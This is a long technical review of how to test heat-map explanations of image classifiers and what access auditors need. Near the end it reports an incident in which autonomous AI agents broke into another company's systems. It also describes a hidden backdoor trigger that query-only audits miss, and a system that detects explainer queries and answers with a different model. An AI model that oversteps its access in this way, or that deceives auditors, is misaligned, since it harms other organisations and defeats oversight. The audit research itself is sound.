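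Another approach is to plant evidence in the data, so that the right answer is known. Hooker and colleagues used it to check ROAR. They generated data with 16 features, only 4 of which carried information about the label, and graded the worst ranking, which put the 12 useless features first. When they removed features in that order without retraining, accuracy fell quickly and the ranking looked good, but with retraining, accuracy did not drop until the useless features were gone.

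An assessor can test an explanation method by pasting into a photograph a small object that raises the target class's score from very low to very high. The original and edited photographs differ only in the pasted object, so the object must be necessary for the high score, and an explanation map that ignores it is wrong. A method that finds such an obvious object may still miss subtler evidence.

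### Stability

A map should also change little when the explainer is run again. An assessor can run the explainer twice on the same image, with new random masks each time, then run it on a copy with slight noise that leaves the scores almost unchanged. If the maps of the original and the noisy copy differ no more than the two maps of the original, the variation comes from sampling and more queries should reduce it. If they differ more, the explanation is sensitive to details that barely affect the classifier's scores.

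Testing a map on a few noisy copies of the image can miss the worst case. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) instead uses randomised smoothing, which runs the explainer on many noisy copies and combines the results. This gives guarantees for individual pixels of the combined map under small changes to the image, and the paper applies it to 12 methods, including mask-based ones. With 5,000 queries per map, 100 copies would take 500,000 queries. The guarantees don't cover the original map, and they concern only stability, so a map that meets them can still be wrong about the classifier.

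### Which tests can an outsider run?

| Test | What it needs | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion and insertion with several baselines | Queries | Run it |
| ROAD | Queries | Run it |
| Planted evidence | Queries | Run it |
| Repeated runs and slightly altered images | Queries | Run it |
| ROAR | The training data and many training runs | Use ROAD |
| Random weights | The weights | Shuffle the scores among the masks |
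| Dropping tokens, Activation-Deactivation | Changes to the network's calculation | Ask for an interface that accepts masks |
| A blank image made for the network | The network's internals | Ask the operator for the image |

ROAD is cheap once a map exists. Removing five different shares of the pixels in both orders takes ten queries.

### Comparisons by people without a method to sell

Most comparisons of explanation methods come from researchers who are proposing one of them. Even Picard and colleagues, who study the baseline, include two developers of the Sobol method. Their results don't consistently rank white-box methods above or below query-only ones, because the deletion ranking depends on the baseline. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, described earlier, even the query-only methods had different strengths. Occlusion was usually better at pointing to the object, while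 RISE was more stable.

The mammography audit *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) is more informative about how to test a map. It tested whether the maps are worse for patients with dense breasts, which look white on an X-ray, as many cancers do. It compared two white-box methods, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, with occlusion on 1,345 X-ray views of cancers that radiologists had outlined.

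One measure was the pointing game, which counted a hit if the map's peak lay within 5 mm of the cancer. The other, energy lift, compares the average map value inside the outline with the average in the rest of the breast:

$$\lambda = \log_2 \frac{E/|M|}{(1-E)/|B \setminus M|}$$

Here $E$ is the share of the map's total that falls on the cancer, $|M|$ is the cancer's area and $|B \setminus M|$ is the area of the rest of the breast. If a cancer covers 1% of the breast and gets 2% of the total, the lift is about 1 bit. A uniform map scores 0 whatever the size of the cancer, so 0 is the chance level.

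Grad-CAM's peak hit 58% of the cancers in non-dense breasts but 44% in dense ones. The other two methods had similar gaps. A random peak would have hit slightly more often in dense breasts, so luck doesn't explain the gaps. The table gives the gaps in energy lift before and after adjusting for differences between the cases. The main difference was that dense breasts had more calcifications (clusters of tiny calcium specks), and all the maps did worse on these.

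| Method | Gap in bits | Adjusted gap in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −0.86 | −0.15 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.62 | +0.10 |
| Occlusion | −1.27 | −0.56 |

Only occlusion kept a statistically significant gap. Most of that gap came from one of the three networks, and it was no longer significant when Jaheen adjusted each method separately, so this result does not show that query-only methods are less fair to these patients.

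The controls help show why a map is bad. An image-only map, which uses no classifier and marks small spots that stand out from their surroundings, had a gap of 0.44 bits, so cancers in dense breasts are harder to see regardless of the classifier. With random weights, the gap disappeared for both white-box methods, so their gap depends on what the networks learned. Jaheen also filled in each cancer from the surrounding tissue and compared the fall in the malignancy score with the fall after filling in up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere. The networks relied less on the cancer in dense breasts, so in some cases the map may have missed the cancer because the classifier did.

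ROAD supports this reading. In 94% to 99% of views, removing the map's highest-ranked pixels lowered the score more than removing its lowest-ranked ones. Since Grad-CAM's peak missed about half of the cancers, most of those misses must have come from maps that still contained some information about what the classifier used. However, this is a weak test, because a map only has to do better than an uninformative one to pass.

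The audit used old film images, and every view contained something a radiologist had already found. With Grad-CAM, the adjusted gap varied as much between training runs of the same network as between different networks. An audit of one trained classifier may therefore not hold for a retrained version, even one with the same design.

### What no heat map can establish

Some explanation methods will still disagree even with better tests. Sarpong and Commey cite a study in which Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction. They also cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can meet all of a small set of reasonable requirements. Sarpong and Commey conclude that disagreement is mathematically unavoidable, and that asking which of two maps is correct usually means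 asking which requirements one prefers.

Some disagreements between explanations are due to error. Two RISE maps of one image may differ only because each used too few masks, which more queries would fix. Someone can also deliberately manipulate explanations with almost no change to the classifier's predictions.

For the toy classifier, one number per region can't describe the joint effect of A and B, but the statement "hiding A lowers the cow score by 0.6" is true, and an assessor can confirm it with two queries. For a real photograph, the statement also has to specify the baseline, and the assessor can repeat the check with other baselines. If the score falls by similar amounts with grey, a blurred copy and a fill from the surrounding area, the mask's colour is probably not the cause. To test the effect of the mask's shape, the assessor can hide regions of the same shape elsewhere in the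 picture, as Jaheen did.

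## Do these explanations help the people who rely on the classifier?

A heat map can be completely faithful to the classifier and still not help the person who reads it. The toy cow map gives A and B 0.3 each because together they add 0.6 to the cow score, but it would give them the same values if either one alone added the 0.6. So a reader can't tell from the map what the classifier would do if only A were visible.

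Researchers measure usefulness by giving people a task and comparing those who see heat maps with those who don't. The task might be to predict the classifier's answers, spot its mistakes, or make a diagnosis with its help. Most of these studies used white-box maps, so their results may not apply to query-only ones.

### Learning to predict the classifier

In an early study, Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME, which explains a classifier's decisions using only queries to it. They trained a classifier to tell huskies from wolves on photographs chosen so that it would rely on the background. The explanations helped participants notice this reliance. But the researchers asked participants whether they trusted the classifier, which doesn't show whether they could predict its decisions.

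In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) directly tested how well 1,150 people recruited online could predict a classifier's answers. Participants studied five images with the classifier's answers, and most also saw heat maps. They then predicted its answers for seven new images without maps. Each person did three rounds. On the animal photographs, the classifier was right only half the time, so being able to tell a husky from a wolf did not help participants predict its answers.

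The table gives the average percentage of correct predictions over the three rounds. Guessing would score 50%.

| What participants saw | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| A map made without the classifier | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Occlusion (query-only) | 74.9 | 82.6 | 55.4 |
| Grad-CAM (white-box) | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |
| SmoothGrad (white-box) | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
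| Plain gradient (white-box) | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |

When the classes were huskies and wolves, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad all gave statistically significant gains. The classifier relied on snow or grass, and a heat map can show this at a glance. A watermark should be just as easy to notice, because it is also in a part of the image that should be irrelevant to the class.

The leaves came from two plant families that lay people can't distinguish by shape. Here the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped significantly, while occlusion's gain of about 7 points was not significant. No map helped people predict when an ImageNet network would confuse kit foxes with red foxes. (Even without maps, participants were not far above guessing on the foxes, so 15 examples may simply have been too few to learn from.)

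Colin and colleagues also compared usefulness with faithfulness, as measured by the deletion score. More faithful maps were not more useful and, if anything, were slightly less so. This is not good evidence that faithfulness makes maps less useful, because the comparison covered six methods and three datasets, and the deletion score depends on the baseline. But it does mean a good deletion score can't replace a test with people.

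### Spotting a wrong answer

Someone who relies on a classifier mostly needs to know when to overrule it. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 lay participants a photograph with a network's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some participants also got a heat map from Grad-CAM or Extremal Perturbations, both white-box methods. Others got a map of the most eye-catching object, made without the classifier, or the three most similar training photographs from the predicted class.

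| Shown with the label | ImageNet, % correct | Dog breeds, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Confidence and Extremal Perturbations | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Confidence and a map made without the classifier | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Confidence and similar training photographs | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, the heat maps made no significant difference. On dog breeds, Extremal Perturbations and the similar photographs made people significantly worse at the task. Participants who saw explanations tended to accept the classifier's label more often, and that label was wrong for two-thirds of the images in the study. The researchers had altered some of those images to fool the classifier.

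Nguyen and colleagues also estimated the results for ordinary photographs in their usual proportions. On ImageNet, people with heat maps did 6 to 8 percentage points better than a rule that accepted any label above a fixed confidence. Without a map, people who saw the photograph and the confidence score beat the rule by about 4 points. The map made without the classifier helped too, so the rest of the gain may have little to do with explaining the classifier. On dog breeds, people with maps did worse than the rule.

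The similar photographs did best on ordinary images of both kinds. However, finding them required the training images and the network's internal features, which an outsider doesn't have.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies with 50 participants each. In one, people saw a photograph of a bird with a Grad-CAM map of the network's prediction, but no species name, and judged whether the prediction was right. They believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones.

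Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but their study can't show that the maps made people more trusting because it had no group without maps. They left out such a group because its participants would have had nothing to judge by. In the study, the maps were little help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

People still like explanations. For high-risk uses, participants in Kim and colleagues' study said they would need, on average, 10.9% higher accuracy to choose a model without explanations over one with them.

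### Where the classifier looked, and what it saw there

Colin and colleagues explain the fox result by arguing that a heat map shows where the evidence is but not how the classifier used it. If a map highlights a fox's ears, the reader still doesn't know whether their shape, size or colour mattered. The researchers measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and found that maps were less useful when the regions were more alike. This fits their explanation, but they compared only three pairs of classes, so some other difference between the datasets could be responsible.

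*Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers put a black sticker on the 3 of a 35 mph sign. A Tesla read the sign as 85 mph and accelerated. A faithful heat map would presumably have highlighted the sign, which is the part of the scene a driver would want the car to use, whereas a message giving the limit as 85 mph would have exposed the error.

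Not all clinicians notice that a heat map shows where a system found something suspicious but not what it identified there. In interviews for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, from 2026, one radiologist said that a heat map boosted his confidence "because I can see what it saw", though it showed him only the location. Other radiologists wanted to know more, such as whether the system had classified a spot as a calcified nodule or a soft-tissue mass. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, also from 2026, surgeons rated saliency maps the least effective of the techniques they tried.

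An explanation can show what mattered by changing the image until the classifier's answer changes. In a 2022 study by Mertes and colleagues, 118 people without medical training saw either altered images of this kind, LIME maps or maps from layer-wise relevance propagation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reports that the altered images did better on understanding, trust and satisfaction. An outsider can submit such an image to the classifier to check that the answer changes, but a generated image may differ from the original in several ways at once.

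Explanations can also use the specialist's own terms. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, published in 2025, compared 76 dermatologists' diagnoses when they saw only an AI's predictions and when they also saw explanations modelled on dermatologists' reasoning. With the explanations, their balanced accuracy, which averages the percentage of melanomas and the percentage of harmless lesions classified correctly, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Of the 76, 34 improved and 20 got worse. The explanations came from a system designed to give them, so the result is not evidence that maps made by an outsider through queries would help.

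### Clinicians, inspectors and drivers

Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Of the 101 uses of explanation methods in these studies, 45 involved gradient-based methods and 23 involved methods that alter the input, such as LIME and SHAP. RISE appears once, in a proof of concept for detecting brain haemorrhages. So there is very little direct evidence on whether query-only maps help doctors.

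Most of the studies that measured trust found that explanations increased it, and 23 of the 34 that measured decisions found an improvement. But only six studies directly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from the AI's mistakes. Two of them found a benefit, both with methods designed to make clinicians think harder, and two found harm. Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight of the 51 studies as having a low risk of bias.

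One of those eight, by Jin and colleagues in 2024, measured the effect of the maps separately from the effect of the AI's predictions. Thirty-five neurosurgeons graded brain tumours correctly 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% when they also saw white-box SmoothGrad maps. The gain from adding the maps was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes that the maps prompted were wrong.

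Maps have not reliably protected doctors from a bad model either. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes an earlier study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they used a biased AI with explanations. The AI's bias caused the drop, and the explanations didn't help the clinicians recognise it. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (2023), Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues studied mammograms, using heat maps made by hand rather than by an explanation method. Ud Din and colleagues report that neither these maps nor maps with added numbers reduced the radiologists' reliance on wrong suggestions.

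Newer studies have not changed this picture much:

- In a 2025 study by Rezaeian and colleagues, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer less accurately as the AI's explanations became more detailed. The review classes the maps as gradient-based.
- Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 physicians about written and visual explanations. Half of the participants trusted false diagnoses.
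- *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, from 2026, reports that three radiologists improved from 96.7% to 99.9% with Grad-CAM. They always read each scan without the map first, so some of the gain, and of the time saved, may come from seeing the scan twice.

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (November 2026) said there was still only thin evidence that readers will notice when a model relies on the wrong part of an image.

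The results for factory inspectors are more encouraging. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) randomly assigned Siemens workers to see either a quality score alone or the same score with a heat map of possible defects. Workers with the map did better. The task suits heat maps because a worker can look at the marked spot and see whether the product is damaged. The map also came from the inspection system, not from an outside explainer.

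Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, simulated inspection in a chocolate factory. Highlighting the relevant areas made people faster, but whether they made fewer errors depended on the accuracy of both the AI and the highlights.

Research on drivers is less advanced. Atakishiyev and colleagues found few studies of how explanations affect safety, and their own evidence comes from case studies and analyses of models. *Saliency-Based Attention Shifting* (2025) proposes a system that tracks a driver's gaze and uses visual and audio cues to direct it to a hazard when the car hands over control. The paper does not test whether drivers react better with the system.

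### Do maps for several classes help?

A single map for the top class may look convincing because the reader has nothing to compare it with. Kim and colleagues tested this by showing people Grad-CAM maps for four bird species side by side, without the species names. Participants picked the correct species 71.2% of the time when the network was right and 26.4% when it was wrong, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

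People were better at identifying which species the network had chosen, and were right 53.6% of the time even when the network was wrong. So the maps carried some information about the network's choice, but this didn't help people see that the choice was a mistake.

Some newer studies also test whether people can connect a map to a class. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) asked 200 participants which of two objects in a photograph a map referred to. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) asked people to name the class from only the part of the image that a map kept, with the same area allowed for each method. These are good tests of whether a map is target-specific and readable, but someone could do well on both and still accept every wrong answer from the classifier.

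The evidence for contrastive maps is weaker still. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) describes a study by Goyal and colleagues in which 26 participants scored 77.8% with regions that explained why the answer was one class rather than another, 74.3% with regions for a single class, and 71.1% with no explanation. The differences were significant only at confidence levels of 87% and 51%, below the usual 95%, so they could easily be due to chance.

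In a 2025 study, Cabitza and colleagues gave ten clinicians evidence both for and against a diagnosis. According to Ud Din and colleagues, this improved the clinicians' accuracy and helped them judge when to trust the AI. The result suggests that contrasting evidence may help when it makes people weigh an alternative, but ten clinicians are too few to confirm this, and the study did not test pairs of heat maps from a query-only method.

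An operator can run such a test with its own users before relying on query-only maps. Some users would see only the classifier's answer and others would also see the map, with some images that the classifier is known to get wrong. The operator could also borrow a task from *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020), in which people predicted the classifier's response when only certain patches of an image were visible. The operator can find the correct answer to each question by querying the classifier once. Such studies are cheap with lay participants. Kim and colleagues paid $70 for a Grad-CAM study with 50 people, though radiologists would cost considerably more.

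## When do safety assessors need to see inside the network?

A heat map helps someone check one decision, but a safety assessor usually has to judge whether a classifier is fit for use at all. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that queries are not enough for this. A finite number of queries can reveal a failure but can't rule one out without further assumptions.

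Suppose someone has hidden a rule in the toy classifier that adds 0.9 to the sheep score whenever a small yellow square appears. An ordinary photograph has no such square, so all 16 masks give the same scores as they would without the rule. The assessor could run a perfect query-only explainer on thousands of ordinary photographs and never discover the rule.

But if a picture with the square caused an accident, hiding the square would lower the sheep score, and a query-only map could show that effect. So the argument for needing to see inside the network is much stronger for certifying a classifier than for explaining a decision it has already made.

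Casper and colleagues describe what each kind of inside access adds:

- **Gradients** make it much cheaper to search for inputs that cause failures. Many query-only attacks spend their queries estimating a gradient that one backward pass would supply.
- **Activations** can show what information the network has extracted. An assessor could train a small model to guess from them which hospital's scanner took a picture. If it can't, that is some evidence that the diagnosis doesn't depend on the scanner, although a better model might succeed.
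- **Weights** allow further training, which can bring out dormant abilities, and detailed study of the network's calculation.

They also want assessors to see training data, code and internal test results. Looking at the training photographs might have exposed the husky classifier's reliance on snow before anyone made a heat map.

Casper and colleagues add that query-only explanations are often misleading, and that access to the network's internals widens the choice of methods. Both points are fair, but having more methods to choose from doesn't guarantee a better map. In Hooker and colleagues' retraining test, several gradient maps did no better than a random ranking of pixels.

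### Access without handing over the model

Assessors can study the inside of a network without receiving a copy of its weights. Casper and colleagues propose an interface through which assessors run their own analyses on the operator's servers. Assessors could develop these analyses on a mock model first. The results still need checking before release, because gradients and some combinations of weights and activations can help an outsider reconstruct the network. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that designing an interface that is both flexible and secure is an open problem.

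Assessors could also work on the operator's premises, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do at nuclear sites. Confidentiality contracts and conflict-of-interest rules, which already bind financial auditors, would restrict how assessors share or use what they remember.

Few developers so far give outside assessors access to model internals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which covers the most advanced general-purpose systems, describes this access as highly limited and dependent on the developer's discretion.

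### The case for testing from outside

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that a meaningful audit requires at least query access, which other evidence can supplement but not replace. The same training data or network design can produce many different models. Only the trained model shows how the system will behave, and querying it is like crash-testing a car.

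Queries also test the whole system, including any cropping, thresholds and hand-written rules around the network. An assessor who studied only the weights could miss an error in the image-resizing code. The same test works for every vendor's product and still works if the network's design changes. Answering queries also discloses less than sharing the weights would.

Cen and Alur write that query results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system behaves in practice, but this assumes the operator answers honestly. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack by Slack and colleagues on LIME and SHAP that violates this assumption. The altered inputs these methods submit look unlike real data, so a dishonest system can recognise them and answer with a different model that lacks the fault. If a classifier relies on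 a watermark, the answer to every masked copy of the image would then wrongly suggest that it relies on the animal.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much access to a model's internals helps catch a related trick, where the developer returns the model's response to a different input. They trained detectors on about 1,050 small classifiers and tested them on other classifiers. With only the predicted label, the detectors did no better than guessing, with an AUC of about 0.50. Adding the logit raised the average AUC by 0.08, the last hidden layer added another 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing.

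Seeing inside the network helped little with a different task, estimating how much a classifier's average prediction differs between two groups of people. It reduced the error by 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the estimating network was large enough. This makes sense because the difference depends only on the classifier's outputs. "Hiding A lowers the cow score by 0.6" is also a claim about outputs, so queries should be enough to check it too, provided the answers are genuine.

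These classifiers had five inputs each, so the numbers don't apply to image networks. A developer could also fake the activations, though Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder than faking a label. An assessor with the weights can also run the model privately and compare its answers with the deployed service's.

### An early comparison in security systems

Warnecke and colleagues provide the best-known evidence that white-box explanations are better than black-box ones. They compared three methods of each kind on four neural networks that detect malicious apps, malicious PDF files or vulnerable code. Their measures included a deletion score, where lower is better, and the share of top features that repeated runs had in common.

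| Method | Access | Deletion score | Overlap between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | White-box | 0.431 | 1.000 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | White-box | 0.454 | 1.000 |
| LIME | Queries | 0.582 | 0.353 |
| Plain gradient | White-box | 0.600 | 1.000 |
| LEMNA | Queries | 0.702 | 0.289 |
| SHAP | Queries | 0.823 | 0.279 |

(LEMNA is a relative of LIME designed for security software.)

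Warnecke and colleagues conclude that white-box methods rank higher on every criterion, but LIME's average was slightly better than the plain gradient's. LIME and LEMNA also used only 500 altered copies per explanation, while some apps had more than 500,000 features. With fewer queries than features, an ordinary regression can't determine every feature's effect, so the small number of queries probably explains part of the poor overlap.

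Later results on photographs show a different ranking. In Gu and colleagues' tests, RISE and HSIC beat Integrated Gradients on both insertion and deletion. Photographs are easier than programs for query-only methods because neighbouring pixels can be grouped into a few dozen regions, while a program's instructions have no such obvious grouping.

For people who can't see inside a classifier, Warnecke and colleagues suggest using LIME, or training a copy of the classifier and explaining the copy with a white-box method. On average, the copies' explanations shared about 70% of their top ten features with the originals' for Android apps and 55% for PDF files. A copy's explanation may be enough to suggest what to test next, but an assessor shouldn't report it as the reason for the original's decision.

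### Explanations with a guarantee

Some explanations come with a mathematical proof. If $E$ is a set of pixels in image $x$, the proof establishes that

$$x'_i = x_i \text{ for } i \in E, \quad |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for } i \notin E \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \arg\max_c S_c(x') = \arg\max_c S_c(x)$$

If the pixels in $E$ stay fixed, the class cannot change as long as each of the other pixels changes by at most $\varepsilon$. This requirement is stricter than the one for ReX's sufficient regions, which keep the class for the particular fillings the search has tried.

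Trying every allowed change is infeasible. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a grey pixel can take up to 25 of the usual 256 brightness levels. Varying just ten such pixels can produce about 95 trillion different images.

A proof covers every value of the unfixed inputs at once by calculating with ranges. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example with three inputs, where the second and third are fixed at 1 and the first varies from 0 to 1. A hidden unit that computes $2x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3$ must then lie between 3 and 5. Continuing this calculation through to the output puts one class score between 15 and 22 and the other between 46 and 55, so the second class always scores higher.

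These methods normally need the network's weights because each step multiplies a range by them. Queries could support a proof if the assessor knew a limit on how fast the scores can change. For example, if one class leads by 2 and the lead can change by at most 10 per unit of distance, every image within a distance of 0.2 gets the same class. But someone has to establish that limit, usually from the weights. Proving the result on a copy of the classifier doesn't help either, because the guarantee may not hold for the original (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026, *FAME*).

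To find a small set of fixed pixels, the usual algorithm starts with every pixel fixed and tries to free them one at a time. A pixel stays free if a proof still succeeds. This takes one check per input feature (*VeriX*, 2022). If a check ends without an answer, the pixel stays fixed, so the set is still valid but may be larger than necessary.

The checks can take a very long time. A ReLU whose input might be positive or negative splits the problem into two cases, and 20 such units can produce over a million cases.

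This is how far the methods have got:

- Bassan and colleagues took about 2 minutes per handwritten digit, 20 minutes per CIFAR-10 photograph and almost 3 hours per traffic sign.
- Boumazouza and colleagues needed about 7 seconds for a traffic sign on a different convolutional network, if they accepted a set that might not be minimal. They also produced what they believe are the first such explanations for a small ResNet on CIFAR-10.
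- De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, handled a seven-layer network with 230,000 activations and 17.2 million weights.

None of these experiments comes close to testing an ordinary ImageNet classifier. The last network has nearly as many weights as some of those classifiers, but its pictures are tiny and it was trained to be provably robust. Even so, many checks ran out of time. De Palma and colleagues therefore sort pixels into those proved irrelevant, those for which they found a change that alters the class, and those still undecided. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, so if each number counts as a feature, a 224 by 224 picture would need about 49 times as many checks. Each check would probably also be harder.

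Sampling is much faster but proves much less. Bassan and colleagues checked sets from two sampling methods, Anchors and SIS, on 100 images per dataset. At most 25% of the sets were sufficient for digits, 3% for CIFAR-10 and 17% for traffic signs. If the class holds under 3,000 random changes, an assessor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of such changes would alter it, but an attacker may look for those rare exceptions.

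The guarantee also covers only very small changes to the image, though it covers all of them. For traffic signs, Boumazouza and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 0.01$, which is less than three brightness levels out of 255, so their proof doesn't show what happens when mud covers half the sign. Querying the network with part of the image masked tests that directly, but only for one pattern of mud.

### What the rules ask for

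Article 13 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for deployers, the organisations using them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 86 gives a person affected by certain decisions the right to an explanation from the deployer of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

Neither article prescribes heat maps or any other method. Article 86 applies to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. A tumour classifier usually counts as high-risk by a separate route, as a medical device, so a patient would generally have no claim under Article 86.

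Annex VII of the EU AI Act lets a notified body (an independent certifier) access the trained model and its parameters only if this is necessary and other reasonable ways of checking have proved insufficient. The body must give reasons for its request.

Under the original timetable, the high-risk rules were to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Operators should check the amended timetable.

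US, Canadian and British regulators published joint transparency principles for medical devices in June 2024. Under these principles, manufacturers should communicate a device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, its logic. The principles are not binding and do not specify an explanation method.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning separates the explanations that crews need during operation from those that engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need. The paper does not prescribe an explanation method, but the agency expects applicants to supply evidence about the data, the training and the trained model. Nobody could produce all of this evidence by only querying the model.

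### Who needs which access?

| Role | Main question | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| User | Should I accept this answer? | The answer and an explanation that user tests have shown to help |
| Operator | Does the system work here, and has it changed? | Queries, logs and the vendor's documentation; the weights if it built the model |
| Accident investigator | What led to this decision? | The original image and the exact system version, with unlimited queries; weights and training data if tampering or a training fault is possible |
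| Certifier | Is the system acceptable before use? | Queries to the finished system and development records; supervised access to the weights for proofs and searches for hidden triggers |

Whether assessors can see inside the network often depends more on who holds the model than on whether they need to. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* describes outside regulators and incident teams as the typical investigators who can see only a model's inputs and outputs. A vendor may also update its model after an accident without telling anyone, and any later explanation would then describe the wrong network. The operator should therefore keep the image, the scores, the time and the version number, and the vendor should keep a digitally signed copy of the weights.

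Working at the developer's offices doesn't ensure useful access either. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, limited to seven agreed questions, and could not query the main model involved. An investigator who couldn't query a classifier after an accident would be unable even to hide part of the image and check whether the classification changed.
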